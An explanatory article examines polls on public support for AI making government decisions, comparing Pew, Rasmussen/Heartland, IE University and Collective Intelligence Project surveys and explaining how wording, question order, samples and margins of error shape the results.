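# How reliable are polls showing public support for AI making government decisions?

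## What do polls on AI in government ask, and when is a poll reliable?

Polls on AI in government measure how willing people are to let artificial intelligence take part in decisions that politicians and public officials now make. Universities, research organisations and commercial pollsters have run them since at least 2019. Their results differ widely, even within the same country and year.

In autumn 2025, 41% of likely American voters under 40 supported a proposal to take power from most lawmakers and let an AI system control most policy decisions, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025). A few months earlier, 4% of American adults told Pew Research Center (2025) that AI should play a big role in decisions about how to govern the country.

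Part of that 37-percentage-point gap may be real. Voters under 40 are only part of the adult population, and a proposal to transfer power differs from a question about how large a role AI should have. The rest could come from the wording, a habit of saying yes, opinions people make up on the spot, or the kind of people who fill in surveys.

### What pollsters ask about

Pollsters in this field ask about several different things, and a person can say yes to one and no to another without any contradiction.

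In a competence question, pollsters ask whether an AI could make better decisions than politicians do. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs online surveys across dozens of countries under the name Global Dialogues. In the ninth round, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. Someone could agree because they have a low opinion of politicians, even if they have no enthusiasm for AI, and agreeing doesn't commit them to supporting any change in how their country works.

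Other questions concern assistance, where AI informs or advises a human, such as a politician or a citizen, who makes the decision. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) examined how legitimate citizens find three arrangements: EU politicians decide alone, an algorithm decides alone, or politicians decide after an algorithm makes suggestions. CIP offered its participants an AI that helps them understand an issue while they decide. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of attitudes to AI, concluded that people tend to be more supportive where AI adds to human abilities and more sceptical where it replaces human judgement.

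Delegation means that AI makes a decision in place of a human official or representative, and polls ask about very different amounts of it. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) reports that one in four Europeans would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. Two years later, the same university asked people in 11 countries about the more limited step of replacing some national parliamentarians with an AI that had access to the respondents' data, according to NBC Washington. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 survey on a still milder version, in which more than 60% approved of giving AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%. Politicians who agreed with one another would win every vote under that rule, so supporting it is very different from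 supporting Rasmussen's proposal.

Finally, a pollster can ask whether a government office should use AI for a specific task. In Pew's survey, 70% saw at least a small role for AI in searching benefit claims for fraud, and 33% saw one in choosing jurors. IE University found 79% of Europeans comfortable with AI that helps job seekers find openings and 77% in favour of using it to manage city traffic, according to Apolitical's *Report shows wide generational “AI divide”*. These results can fairly be called support for AI in government, but they have almost no bearing on who people think should make the laws.

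Commentators most easily confuse the belief that AI is competent with support for delegating decisions to it. CIP tested the link by asking participants to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

### Agree-disagree questions and choice questions

Agree-disagree questions, such as CIP's competence question, ask whether respondents agree with a single statement. Because respondents see no rival position, their answers may reflect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Rasmussen's question has the same weakness because it asks whether respondents support or oppose a single proposal.

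A choice question asks which of two or more rival positions the respondent prefers, so the result depends on which alternatives the pollster includes. For example, when CIP asked how people would most like community decisions handled, 3.7% picked an AI that decides on their behalf and 49.7% picked an AI that helps them understand the issues.

The drop from 36.6% to 3.7% can't be attributed entirely to the change of format, because the subject also changed, from competence to delegation and from elected representatives to community decisions. Few participants answering the choice question wanted to hand the decision to anyone, and only 8.4% picked a human to decide for them. Among those who would hand it over, about three in ten chose the AI (roughly 40 people, against 90 who chose a human). The group is small, so this share is rough, but it is weak evidence that much of the drop reflects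 a wish to keep the decision rather than a low opinion of AI.

### What an answer consists of

Survey methodologists treat an answer as a sum. Felderer, Repke and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the Validity and Reliability of Survey Questions*, set out the standard model, which Saris and Andrews published in 1991. In plain terms:

answer = attitude + shift + random error

The attitude is what the person thinks about the issue. The shift is whatever the method adds in a particular direction, for example when people pick the more positive answer to make a good impression. The sample can also shift the overall result, without changing anyone's answer, if the people who take part are keener on AI than those who don't. Random error has no direction. For example, a respondent might misread a line or tick the wrong box, or the sample might by chance include a few more enthusiasts than usual.

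Suppose that 20% of a country's adults would truly hand decisions to an AI, and that a question's wording leads another 15% to say yes. If every adult answered, 35% would say yes. The table shows the results pollsters would get if they asked this question of random samples of different sizes.

| People in the poll | Margin of error | Where 95 polls in 100 would land |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 32.0% to 38.0% |
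| 10,000 | 0.9 points | 34.1% to 35.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.3 points | 34.7% to 35.3% |

As the sample grows, random error shrinks and the results converge on 35% rather than 20%. The wording moves the same share of people in a sample of 100,000 as in a sample of 1,000, so a larger sample only makes the wrong number more precise. Averaging many polls does not help either if they share the fault. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) makes a similar distinction for election polls, where bias is the error that all polls of an election have in common and variance is the part that differs from poll to poll.

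Careless answers cancel out only when as many people wrongly tick yes as wrongly tick no. Suppose 40 out of 1,000 people want AI to govern, and one person in twenty ticks the opposite of what they mean. The poll would miss two supporters and count 48 opponents as supporters, so measured support would be 8.6% instead of 4%. Random mistakes like these inflate measured support for unpopular positions, however large the sample.

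### Reliability and validity

A question is reliable to the extent that the same people give it the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. Random error lowers reliability because the same person may answer differently next week. A question is valid to the extent that it measures what its results are said to show. A question can have high reliability and low validity, like a bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too high.

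The Saris and Andrews model estimates both. Researchers typically ask about each of three topics in the same three formats. The model attributes variation that stays with a topic across formats to attitude, variation that stays with a format across topics to the method, and the rest to random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that remains after random error is removed, and validity is the share of that remainder that comes from attitude.

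Felderer and colleagues point out that this validity is narrower than the everyday notion, and for polls on AI the difference is large. The calculation uses variation between people, so a loaded question that moves every respondent by the same amount can get a perfect score while its headline percentage is badly off. The score also wouldn't show that readers had mistaken a competence question for a delegation question. CIP asked its competence question in three rounds between March and August 2025, with about 1,000 people each time, and its *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes consistent results, with slightly more agreement in each round. Steady totals like these suggest that the results aren't due to chance, but they don't show what people meant by agreeing, and they can hide equal numbers of people switching in each direction.

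### Samples and the margin of error

In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from the population, so nearly everyone has a known chance of selection. Pew mails a random sample of home addresses an invitation to join its survey panel. Few people accept. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) gives a response rate of 88% for the June survey, but 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it.

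An opt-in sample consists of people who signed up to take surveys, usually online and for a reward. CIP recruits its participants through Prolific, a website for such surveys, and 67% of them are under 35. In Pew's own analyses, opt-in surveys had about twice the average error of probability surveys, which select people at random. But Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random selection no longer signals accuracy. Both work for a firm that sells both kinds of survey.

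The margin of error reported with most polls covers only the error that comes from chance in drawing the sample. For a simple random sample of n people in which a share p gives some answer, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), and 95 samples in 100 will give a result within that distance of the one you would get by asking the whole population the same question. With 1,000 people and a share near one half, the margin is about 3 points. The formula assumes a random sample, so it has no strict meaning for an opt-in sample, although pollsters often report it anyway.

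The margin of sampling error doesn't account for people the pollster had no way of reaching, people who declined to take part, or people who misunderstood the question or misreported their views. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) lists these as sources of error as important as sampling. Polling professionals often mention these problems but give a figure only for sampling error, according to *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024).

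Election polls can be checked against results, so they give some idea of how much error the reported margin leaves out. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, the polling analyst G. Elliott Morris compared 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results. About 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin of error, where chance alone would produce 5%, and Morris concludes that a reported margin of 3 points is in practice nearer 6. Polls on AI in government are probably less accurate, because few people have ever had to consider an AI legislature, whereas voters know what it means to choose between two candidates.

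Polls on AI in government also can't be checked against a certified result, as election polls can. The closest substitute is the vote for the few candidacies in which an AI was supposed to govern. One was the "AI mayor" who ran in Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, and whose support fell in later elections. Votes against such a candidate may reflect opinions of the candidate more than opinions of AI.

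Sampling error explains little of the 37-point gap between the two American polls of 2025. Rasmussen questioned 1,496 people and states a margin of error of 3 points. Pew's margin of 1.6 points applies to its full sample of 5,023, but it asked only a random half of them the question on governing. That raises the margin to about 2.3 points for shares near one half and leaves it at about 1 point for a share as low as 4%. Together, sampling error in the two polls could account for roughly 3 points of the gap, or 6 if doubled, as the election record suggests. The remaining 30-plus points have to come from a difference in what the two groups think, a difference in what the pollsters asked them, or a shift that neither margin measures.

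## What have the main polls found?

Journalists who write about public support for AI in power mostly draw on surveys by IE University in Spain, Rasmussen Reports and Pew Research Center. These pollsters surveyed different people and asked about roles for AI ranging from checking benefit claims to commanding the world's largest militaries.

### Who answered the polls

IE University's Center for the Governance of Change has run the European Tech Insights survey since 2019. In January of that year it questioned 2,500 adults, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). The university says the survey covered eight countries, but the Forum lists seven, omitting Portugal. The centre surveyed 2,769 people across nine European countries, the United States and China in 2021, and roughly 3,000 people across ten European countries in 2024 and again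 in 2025, an average of 250 to 300 people per country. It asked a different question about AI in politics in 2019, 2021 and 2024, so the results can't show whether support rose or fell.

These surveys appear to rely on opt-in samples, and the 2025 one did. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) explains that the panel company Netquest and its affiliates recruit members through social media, direct mail and member referrals, and reward them with small gifts.

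The Heartland Institute, a free-market organisation in Illinois, sponsored the American poll of young voters. According to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), Pulse Opinion Research questioned 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 by telephone and online between 31 October and 2 November 2025. The published results also list StoppingSocialism.com as a partner. A sponsor with a cause has an interest in which questions are asked and how, though this doesn't make the percentages wrong.

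Pew surveyed 5,023 adults between 9 and 15 June 2025, mostly online. It randomly split the sample in half and asked each half about five of ten possible uses of AI.

### Support for AI as a helper

For each use, Pew asked whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role, with "not sure" as a fourth option. On decisions about how to govern the country, 4% chose a big role, 23% a small role and 60% no role, while 13% were not sure. Only two of the ten uses had a larger share choosing no role: judging whether two people could fall in love (66%) and advising people about their faith in God (73%).

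The people who answered Pew's question on governing were far more open to AI searching benefit claims for fraud, with 32% wanting it to play a big role and 38% a small one. Pew asked the other half of the sample about choosing jurors, and 5% wanted AI to play a big role, 28% a small one and 47% none.

A "role" can mean assistance or delegation. Someone who wants ministers to read AI summaries could reasonably choose "small role", and someone who wants them to consult an AI before every vote could choose "big role". But anyone who wants AI to replace politicians has no reason to choose less than "big role". So if Pew's respondents answered carefully, the 4% who chose "big role" is an upper limit on support for full delegation among American adults in mid-2025.

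Three years after its question about parliament, IE University separated full automation from supervised AI more clearly in *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024). The survey asked, "Are you comfortable with the following decisions being made by AI?", and respondents could choose full automation, AI with some human supervision, or neither. On deciding who gets welfare benefits and how much, 12.4% chose full automation, 46.2% chose supervision and 41.4% chose neither. On immigration visas, 9.8% chose full automation and 39.6% chose supervision. On parole, 7.9% chose full automation and 28.1% chose supervision.

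For each of the six tasks in the 2024 survey, including job matching and city traffic, more than twice as many people wanted the AI supervised as would let it run alone. Most supporters of AI in public administration therefore wanted a human to be able to step in. Of all respondents, 86.5% thought governments should get citizens' approval before using AI for these services.

In *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026), YouGov asked Americans about a still milder idea, a chatbot run by the federal government that answers questions about public services. Such a chatbot makes no decisions, so trust in it would be little evidence of how people want the country governed.

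### Support for handing over single decisions

For *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), IE University told respondents that AI can make decisions "with accuracy often surpassing humans", then asked whether they would rather have a human or an AI decide particular matters, with no option for a supervised AI. Among Europeans, 30% chose the AI to decide on their own welfare payments and 33% to decide on a visa to work abroad.

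The 2025 edition has no question about AI in government. The closest question was whether people would prefer a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes or a flawless AI boss, and 90.3% chose the human, with little variation by age or country. This preference may not apply to government, since people may want warmth from a manager that they don't expect from a ministry. Still, the result resembles one from the Global Dialogues, where about two thirds said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it were more accurate than humans.

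### Support for handing over political power

The 2019 result, in which one in four Europeans preferred AI to politicians, is the hardest to interpret because IE University's announcement gives neither the question nor the answer options. Diego Rubio, who then directed the centre, said the result probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians. The university also saw a paradox in its results, because 70% of respondents wanted politicians to take strong measures against automation. But these could be entirely different people from the 25% who preferred AI, since the two figures add up to less than 100%.

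Two years later the centre asked how people would feel about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians in your country" and giving the seats to an AI algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". Of the Europeans who answered, 16% were strongly in favour, 35% were somewhat in favour and 49% were against. This question had no "I don't know" option, though several others in the survey did, such as the one on voting by smartphone.

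In 2024 the centre's question concerned the voter's decision rather than the politician's. It asked people to imagine an app that uses data on their political opinions to suggest candidates, then asked, "Would you trust this app to vote for you if it were possible?" Human candidates would still win the seats, but the AI would choose among them. Across ten countries, 21.2% said yes and 78.8% said no. The share saying yes fell steadily with age, from 34.8% of those aged 18 to 24 to 8.8% of those aged 65 and over. In a separate, small survey of public servants, 5% said yes.

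The Heartland poll tested the most far-reaching proposal. Interviewers first told respondents that some people want AI to take "a more influential role in society" and that many Americans are unhappy with how effective their officials and politicians are. They then asked whether, if AI continues to improve, respondents would support a proposal "to take power away from most human lawmakers" and give an advanced AI system control of most policy decisions. Rasmussen Reports reports that 20% strongly supported the proposal, 21% somewhat supported it, 15% somewhat opposed it, 34% strongly opposed it and 10% were not sure.

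The poll asked about two more proposals in the same form. One would revise the Constitution so that an AI determines the rights of individuals and families, including rights to speech, religion and property. 36% supported it and 56% opposed it. The other would put an AI in control of the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war, which 35% supported and 56% opposed.

Support for AI control of policy was higher among men (46%) than women (37%). The Washington Times (2025) reported support of 55% among conservatives, 45% among moderates and 28% among liberals. Donald Kendal, who directs Heartland's Emerging Issues Center, attributed conservatives' higher support to their more cynical view of institutions.

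A newer result makes it harder to read the 41% as enthusiasm for AI. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in 2026 Pew found 55% of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, which leaves 45% who were not. If young voters in the Heartland poll felt much the same way, then either almost everyone in that 45% backed AI control of policy, or some of the more concerned group backed it too. The second seems far likelier, although the age groups don't match exactly and the surveys were several months apart. Robert Wyllie, a political scientist at Ashland University, drew a similar conclusion when the Times asked about the Heartland poll. He said the answers reflect dissatisfaction with the humans in government more than optimism about technology.

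### The polls side by side

The table orders the results by what AI would do, from being good at decisions, to helping or working under supervision, to taking over political power. If a poll offered several levels of support, the last column gives their total, unless the row names only one level.

| Kind of question | What AI would do | Poll | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Make better decisions than elected representatives | CIP, ninth round | 36.6% |
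| Help or supervision | Play any role in finding benefit fraud | Pew, 2025 | 70% |
| Help or supervision | Play any role in choosing jurors | Pew, 2025 | 33% |
| Help or supervision | Play any role in deciding how to govern | Pew, 2025 | 27% |
| Help or supervision | Decide welfare claims under supervision | IE University, 2024 | 46.2% |
| Help or supervision | Decide visas under supervision | IE University, 2024 | 39.6% |
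| Single decisions | Decide your visa instead of a human | IE University, 2021 | 33% |
| Single decisions | Decide your welfare payments instead of a human | IE University, 2021 | 30% |
| Single decisions | Decide welfare claims automatically | IE University, 2024 | 12.4% |
| Single decisions | Decide visas automatically | IE University, 2024 | 9.8% |
| Political power | Cast your vote | IE University, 2024 | 21.2% |
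| Political power | Hold some seats in parliament | IE University, 2021 | 51% |
| Political power | Play a big role in deciding how to govern | Pew, 2025 | 4% |
| Political power | Make important national decisions instead of politicians | IE University, 2019 | about 25% |
| Political power | Control most policy decisions | Rasmussen Reports, 2025 | 41% |
| Political power | Determine individual rights | Rasmussen Reports, 2025 | 36% |
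| Political power | Control the largest militaries | Rasmussen Reports, 2025 | 35% |

Within a single survey, support can vary widely with what AI would do and whether it would be supervised. In the same half of Pew's sample, support fell from 70% to 27% when the subject changed from benefit fraud to governing. In IE University's 2024 survey, 58.6% accepted AI in welfare decisions in some form, but only 12.4% accepted it without supervision. These gaps of more than 40 points are enough to explain how one newspaper can truthfully report that most people welcome AI in government while another reports that most people reject it.

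Across different surveys, support does not consistently fall as proposals give AI more power. The table's rows on political power include some of the highest figures. In 2021, IE University's European respondents were more willing to give an algorithm seats in parliament (51%) than to let an AI decide their own welfare payments (30%). The rows on political power alone range from 4% to 51%, a spread of 47 points, compared with 66 points for the whole table. By this rough measure, about 70% of the spread remains after excluding the questions about competence, help or single decisions.

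### What separates polls that ask nearly the same thing

The widest gap between similar questions is between Pew's 4% and Rasmussen's 41%. Rasmussen polled only likely voters under 40, but that can explain only part of the gap. People under 40 make up a little over a third of American adults, so if everyone who wanted a big role for AI in Pew's poll were under 40, the share in that age group would be about 11%. If half of that age group were likely voters, and that half included everyone who wanted a big role for AI, the share would reach 22%, still only slightly more than half of 41%. Even that estimate unrealistically assumes that nobody over 40 and no unlikely voter wanted a big role for AI.

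The Heartland question also referred to a future in which AI has improved, whereas Pew asked what role AI should play without mentioning better systems. In the same survey, Pew asked whether AI will ever reach a point where people would trust it to make important decisions for them, and 13% said yes, 54% said no and 33% were not sure. Thinking about future AI may therefore raise support somewhat, although trusting an AI with one's own decisions isn't the same as wanting it to govern everyone. The 13% figure is for adults of all ages, so it can't be compared directly with the 41%, and support among the young could well be higher.

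Comparing polls of Americans of different ages suggests that the form of the question affects the results. In IE University's 2021 survey, 40% of Americans of all ages favoured giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm. Four years later, 41% of young American voters in another poll backed AI control of policy. Both pollsters described one proposal and asked people how far they were for or against it. Pew instead let people choose a small role for AI, and 23% did.

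The surveys differ much less on strong support than on total support. In IE University's 2021 survey, 16% of Europeans were strongly in favour, compared with 20%, 15% and 15% on the three proposals in the Heartland poll. Much of the gap between 51% and 35% comes from people who were "somewhat" in favour, who made up more than two thirds of supporters in the European survey and about half in the American one. Even strong support, though, is several times Pew's 4%.

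In IE University's questions on welfare, the share choosing an AI alone was 30% in 2021 and 12.4% in 2024, but this is not evidence that Europeans turned against AI, because both the answer options and the list of countries changed. In 2021, people who wanted an AI with a human checking its work had to choose either the AI or a human. In 2024, they could choose a supervised AI, and 46.2% did. Some of them would presumably have chosen the AI in 2021.

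Across the three Heartland questions, support fell by only six points from the mildest proposal to the most extreme, even though running policy, defining people's rights and commanding armies are very different powers. A steady third of young voters may be willing to trust an AI with anything, or many respondents may have reacted more to what the questions had in common than to the power proposed. Each question mentions a current problem before the proposal (unhappiness with officials, dissatisfaction with the Constitution and the Supreme Court, or wars) and then asks people to suppose that AI continues to improve.

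### From results to headlines

IE University's 2021 poll asked about reducing the number of parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm, but some descriptions of the result left out that only some seats would be replaced. The summary of the university's own report says that over half of Europeans support replacing their parliamentarians with algorithms, which sounds like all of them. The university's press release, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, also changed algorithms to robots. The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* extended the proposal to the whole government and described all 2,769 respondents as Europeans, although the sample included Americans and Chinese. NBC Washington's site kept the limit, reporting that most Europeans would like to see "some" of their members of parliament replaced.

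The 51% result doesn't reliably show majority support among Europeans. If the 11 countries had samples of similar size, about 2,265 of the respondents were European. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 2 points, so 51% can't be distinguished from an even split. The sample was also probably not random.

Coverage of the 2019 result distorted it in a different way. The university reported a preference between AI and politicians, but TechCentral wrote of "trust in AI over politicians", and the World Economic Forum's headline asked whether AI would be better at governing. A preference for AI does not show that people trust it or that it would govern better, because it may only reflect a low opinion of politicians.

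In 2024 the same survey produced opposite headlines. The press release on Apolitical's site led with the 34% of young Europeans who would let an app vote for them, although the figure for all ages was 21.2%. Davies (2024) wrote in the Euronews article *Europeans don't trust AI when it comes to elections* that the vast majority of Europeans fear AI manipulation in elections. That claim follows the press release, which puts the share at 67%. But that figure comes from a question about whether hackers could change an election result, which doesn't mention AI. When the centre asked directly how AI would be used in elections, 40.1% said mostly in a bad way.

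Published accounts of the Heartland results also differed from the questions asked. Rasmussen's own article says that more than a third of young voters would let AI "replace the U.S. Constitution and the Supreme Court". Respondents were asked about revising the Constitution so that an AI determines people's rights, which is drastic but not the same. The Washington Times printed the policy question without its preamble about unhappy Americans, so readers couldn't know that respondents had heard it. The article's opening sentence also described an AI "capable of running the government more efficiently", a claim that wasn't in the question.

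The same article also overstated opposition, saying that at least six in ten respondents opposed handing policy, military and rights decisions to an AI. The poll found that 49% opposed AI control of policy and 56% opposed each of the other two proposals. Opposition reaches roughly six in ten only if "not sure" answers are counted as opposition.

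## How far does the wording of the question change the result?

Polls on AI in government differ in their samples, dates and answer options as well as their wording, so a gap between two polls can't show how much the wording contributed. Pollsters can measure this with a split-ballot experiment, in which they give random groups within one survey different versions of a question and compare the answers.

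### How a split-ballot experiment works

To test wording, a pollster writes two versions of a question that differ only in the words being tested and randomly assigns one to each respondent. Software usually does the assigning, but Frankovic, then director of surveys at CBS News, notes in *Forbid Or Allow?* that interviewers can also toss a coin or use the last digit of a phone number. The pollster then compares the share of each group that gave a particular answer.

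Because people are assigned to the two groups at random, the groups have about the same mix of ages, parties and opinions. They also answer on the same days, so a news story affects both equally. Any difference too large to be due to chance must therefore come from the wording.

The margin of error on the difference between two groups is wider than on either group's result. With shares near 50%, it is about 6 points for groups of 500 people each and about 4 points for groups of 1,000 each. The comparison is valid even in an opt-in sample because both groups come from the same pool, but the effect might be larger or smaller among people who never take online surveys.

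If two versions of a question that should mean the same thing give different results, at least one of the results must be inaccurate, but the experiment can't show which one.

### "Forbid" and "allow"

Donald Rugg published the best-known split-ballot experiment in 1941. He asked half of a sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Of the first group, 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second would forbid them, although the two policies are the same.

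Rugg thought that "forbid" made "the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent" (quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*). Holleman (2006) ran experiments to explain the gap and concluded in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* that people translate similar attitudes into different answers depending on the verb. On this account, the verb changes how strongly people must hold an opinion before they say yes, but not the opinion itself.

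Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment once in 1974 and twice in 1976. According to Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), nearly 80% of their respondents opposed forbidding the speeches, while about 55% favoured allowing them. Americans had become far more tolerant since Rugg's time, yet the gap was still around 25 points. If its wording stays the same, a question can therefore track changes in opinion quite well even when the wording distorts the level of support.

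*Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) reports that later researchers found the gap between "forbid" and "not allow" answers in 36 samples across ten countries. The size of the gap is much less consistent. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) cites an analysis of many such experiments in which the effect was large on average but varied greatly and sometimes ran the other way. The 1989 General Social Survey, part of a long-running American study, found almost no gap over a speech by an admitted communist, which 34% would forbid and 35% would not allow. In the same year, 19% said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% said it should not allow them.

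Some wording changes make no difference. Schuman and Presser asked about "abortion" in one version and "ending a pregnancy" in another, and got the same result. Frankovic considers double-digit gaps the exception, so an unusual poll result may not come from its wording.

### Questions that supply a reason

A pollster can sway answers more strongly by building an argument into the question. YouGov tested this with the European Convention on Human Rights, an international treaty that some British politicians want to leave. In one survey, each respondent got one of three questions. One asked whether they agreed that the UK should leave so that it could better control who enters and leaves the country. Another asked whether they agreed that the UK should remain so that everyone has strict legal protection of their rights. The third, neutral question asked whether the UK should withdraw or stay,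 without giving a reason for either.

| Version of the question | Leave | Stay | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a reason to leave | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| Neutral | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| With a reason to stay | 21% | 61% | 18% |

The "neither" column is what remains after subtracting the other two. Including a reason to leave in the question raised support for leaving by 18 points, while support for staying fell by 7 and the share taking neither side fell by 11. Including a reason to stay raised support for staying by 13 points, all from people who would otherwise have taken neither side. These are net changes, so more individuals may have switched than the totals suggest, but the added support came mainly from people with no firm view.

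Most of the 18 points probably come from the reason, but the questions also differed in format. Both loaded questions asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, while the neutral one offered a choice. When YouGov tested the agree-disagree format separately, on help for Ukraine, it found a much smaller effect.

Even a couple of added words can give people a reason to say yes if they appeal to something people care about. In 1974 Schuman and Presser asked whether a speaker hostile to religion should be "allowed to speak", and 65.8% of Americans said yes. When they asked whether he should be "allowed the freedom to speak", 71.7% did. Silber and colleagues repeated this experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries and found the effect in only five, where people value freedom especially highly. If that pattern holds more widely, mentioning disappointing politicians before proposing an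 AI government should raise support most where people are most disappointed with politicians.

### The Heartland questions, phrase by phrase

The poll in which 41% of young American voters backed AI control of policy contains several such reasons. The full text appears in Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2025).

The preamble to the Heartland question on lawmakers mentions people who want a bigger role for AI, but not those who object, and then Americans' unhappiness with their officials. It includes no argument against the proposal, such as that voters couldn't remove an AI at the next election. The question itself is worded "would you support", without "or oppose", although respondents could choose to oppose. YouGov's question with a reason to leave is also one-sided, but the reason comes after the proposal.

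All three proposals depend on the condition "If AI continues to improve", which doesn't specify how much AI would improve or at what. One respondent might imagine slightly better chatbots and another a system that never makes mistakes. A condition can also remove an objection that people would otherwise raise. In its 2021 survey, IE University asked whether people would be willing to vote by smartphone if internet voting "was 100% secure", and 72% of Europeans said yes. The report's list of key findings omits the condition and presents this willingness as a preference for voting by smartphone.

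The condition in the Heartland question is vaguer and probably raised support less. In the Global Dialogues, about two thirds of respondents opposed letting AI make the rules, even under the much stronger assumption that it is more accurate than humans.

The question on militaries also includes a purpose for the proposal, reducing war deaths. Respondents who doubt that an AI would achieve this have to oppose a proposal presented as saving lives. The question on the Constitution includes no such purpose, yet support was almost the same, at 36% compared with 35% for the question on militaries. This could mean that the purpose had no effect, or that it made up for the military proposal being more alarming. Testing these explanations would require asking the question on militaries without the purpose.

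Some of the wording probably reduced support. "Take power away from most human lawmakers" is blunt and may put people off, as "forbid" does. A question about letting AI make more policy decisions would sound milder and might get more support, even if the resulting system were the same. More of the phrases push support up than down, but we can't tell from the text alone which group has the larger effect.

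### The order of the questions

Respondents to the Heartland poll first rated Donald Trump's performance as president and reported their 2024 vote. They then answered the questions on lawmakers, the Constitution and militaries, in that order.

Earlier questions can change later answers. In a 1948 experiment that Silber and colleagues describe, 37% of Americans said the US should admit communist news reporters. The figure was 73% among people who had first answered whether a communist country should admit American reporters, presumably because refusing would have looked unfair. But when a team repeated the experiment in 36 samples, only 36% of the samples showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. Schuman and Presser concluded that question-order effects can be very large but are "difficult to predict".

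A question about Trump could remind people of what they dislike about government just before a pollster asks about replacing it. If so, it should have raised support most among Trump's opponents. Support was 28% among liberals and 55% among conservatives, so the effect doesn't look large. This evidence is weak, though, because liberals might have been even less supportive without the question.

The order of the three AI questions may matter more. Someone who has just agreed to hand most policy decisions to an AI may feel inconsistent if they then refuse to let it define rights or command armies. That could be one reason support fell by only six points across three very different proposals. Rasmussen could have tested this by asking the questions in a random order and comparing the answers of people who got each question first.

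### Two proposals in one question

IE University's question on parliament combines two changes, reducing the number of parliamentarians and giving seats to an algorithm, but allows only one answer. A voter could choose "somewhat in favour" because they think parliament is too large, while having no view on algorithms, or because they like the algorithm, even if they would happily keep every human member.

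Smaller parliaments can be popular even when AI isn't involved. In 2020, the year before the survey, about 70% of voters in an Italian referendum approved cutting the number of parliamentarians by roughly a third. Support for IE University's proposal was 59% in Italy, the second highest in Europe after Spain's 66%. Spain had held no such referendum, so the wish for a smaller parliament can't explain the whole result, though it could explain a good part of it.

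The question's promise that the algorithm would "maximise your interests" may appeal to people who dislike politicians for serving someone else, but no algorithm could keep that promise for everybody. In a vote on rent control, for example, it would have to let down either the landlord or the tenant. The algorithm's access to personal data might reduce support, since 41% of Europeans in the same survey opposed everyday facial recognition because of distrust or privacy concerns.

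Even when the question included a favourable claim about AI's accuracy, only a quarter of Europeans in the same survey chose an AI to decide on mortgage loans, and about a third chose one for welfare payments. That question named a human as the alternative, whereas the question on parliament named none. The decisions were also more personal, so the comparison can't show how much omitting the alternative raised support for AI in parliament.

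IE University's press release counted every yes as support for the algorithm. Splitting the question in two would have fixed this, with one part asking whether parliament should have more members, fewer, or the same number, and the other asking whether an AI should hold any seats.

### What a neutral version would look like

A neutral version of the Heartland question on lawmakers could read:

> Who should make most public policy decisions: elected lawmakers, or an AI system? Or are you not sure?

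The pollster would reverse the order of lawmakers and the AI for half the respondents, in case people favour whichever option comes first. This version leaves out the complaints about politicians and the assumption about future AI, and it names the current arrangement as an alternative. It doesn't include the option of lawmakers taking advice from an AI, which would probably draw supporters away from the AI, as the "small role" may have done in Pew's survey. Even a neutral question therefore involves choices that affect the result.

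Comparing the neutral version with the original would give the total effect of the wording, but not the effect of each phrase. For that, the pollster would need several versions that each change one thing:

| Version | Change from the original | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | The starting point |
| B | No preamble | The effect of the complaints about politicians |
| C | No "If AI continues to improve" | The effect of supposing better AI |
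| D | "Have an AI system make" instead of "take power away" | The effect of the blunt description |
| E | The neutral question | The combined effect of all the changes |

No pollster or researcher appears to have published a split-ballot test on AI replacing lawmakers, though one would cost very little. Rasmussen could have divided its 1,496 respondents in half and detected any difference larger than about 5 points between versions A and E. With five groups of about 300 people, the threshold would be about 8 points, so testing every phrase would need a larger sample.

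A test like this could also include an extra group like the one in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a 2026 experiment on whether human-like descriptions of AI change people's views. That group read articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI, to check that a single reading session could shift opinions detectably. Without such a group, a result of "no effect" might only mean that the experiment was too weak to find one.

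### What experiments on AI have found

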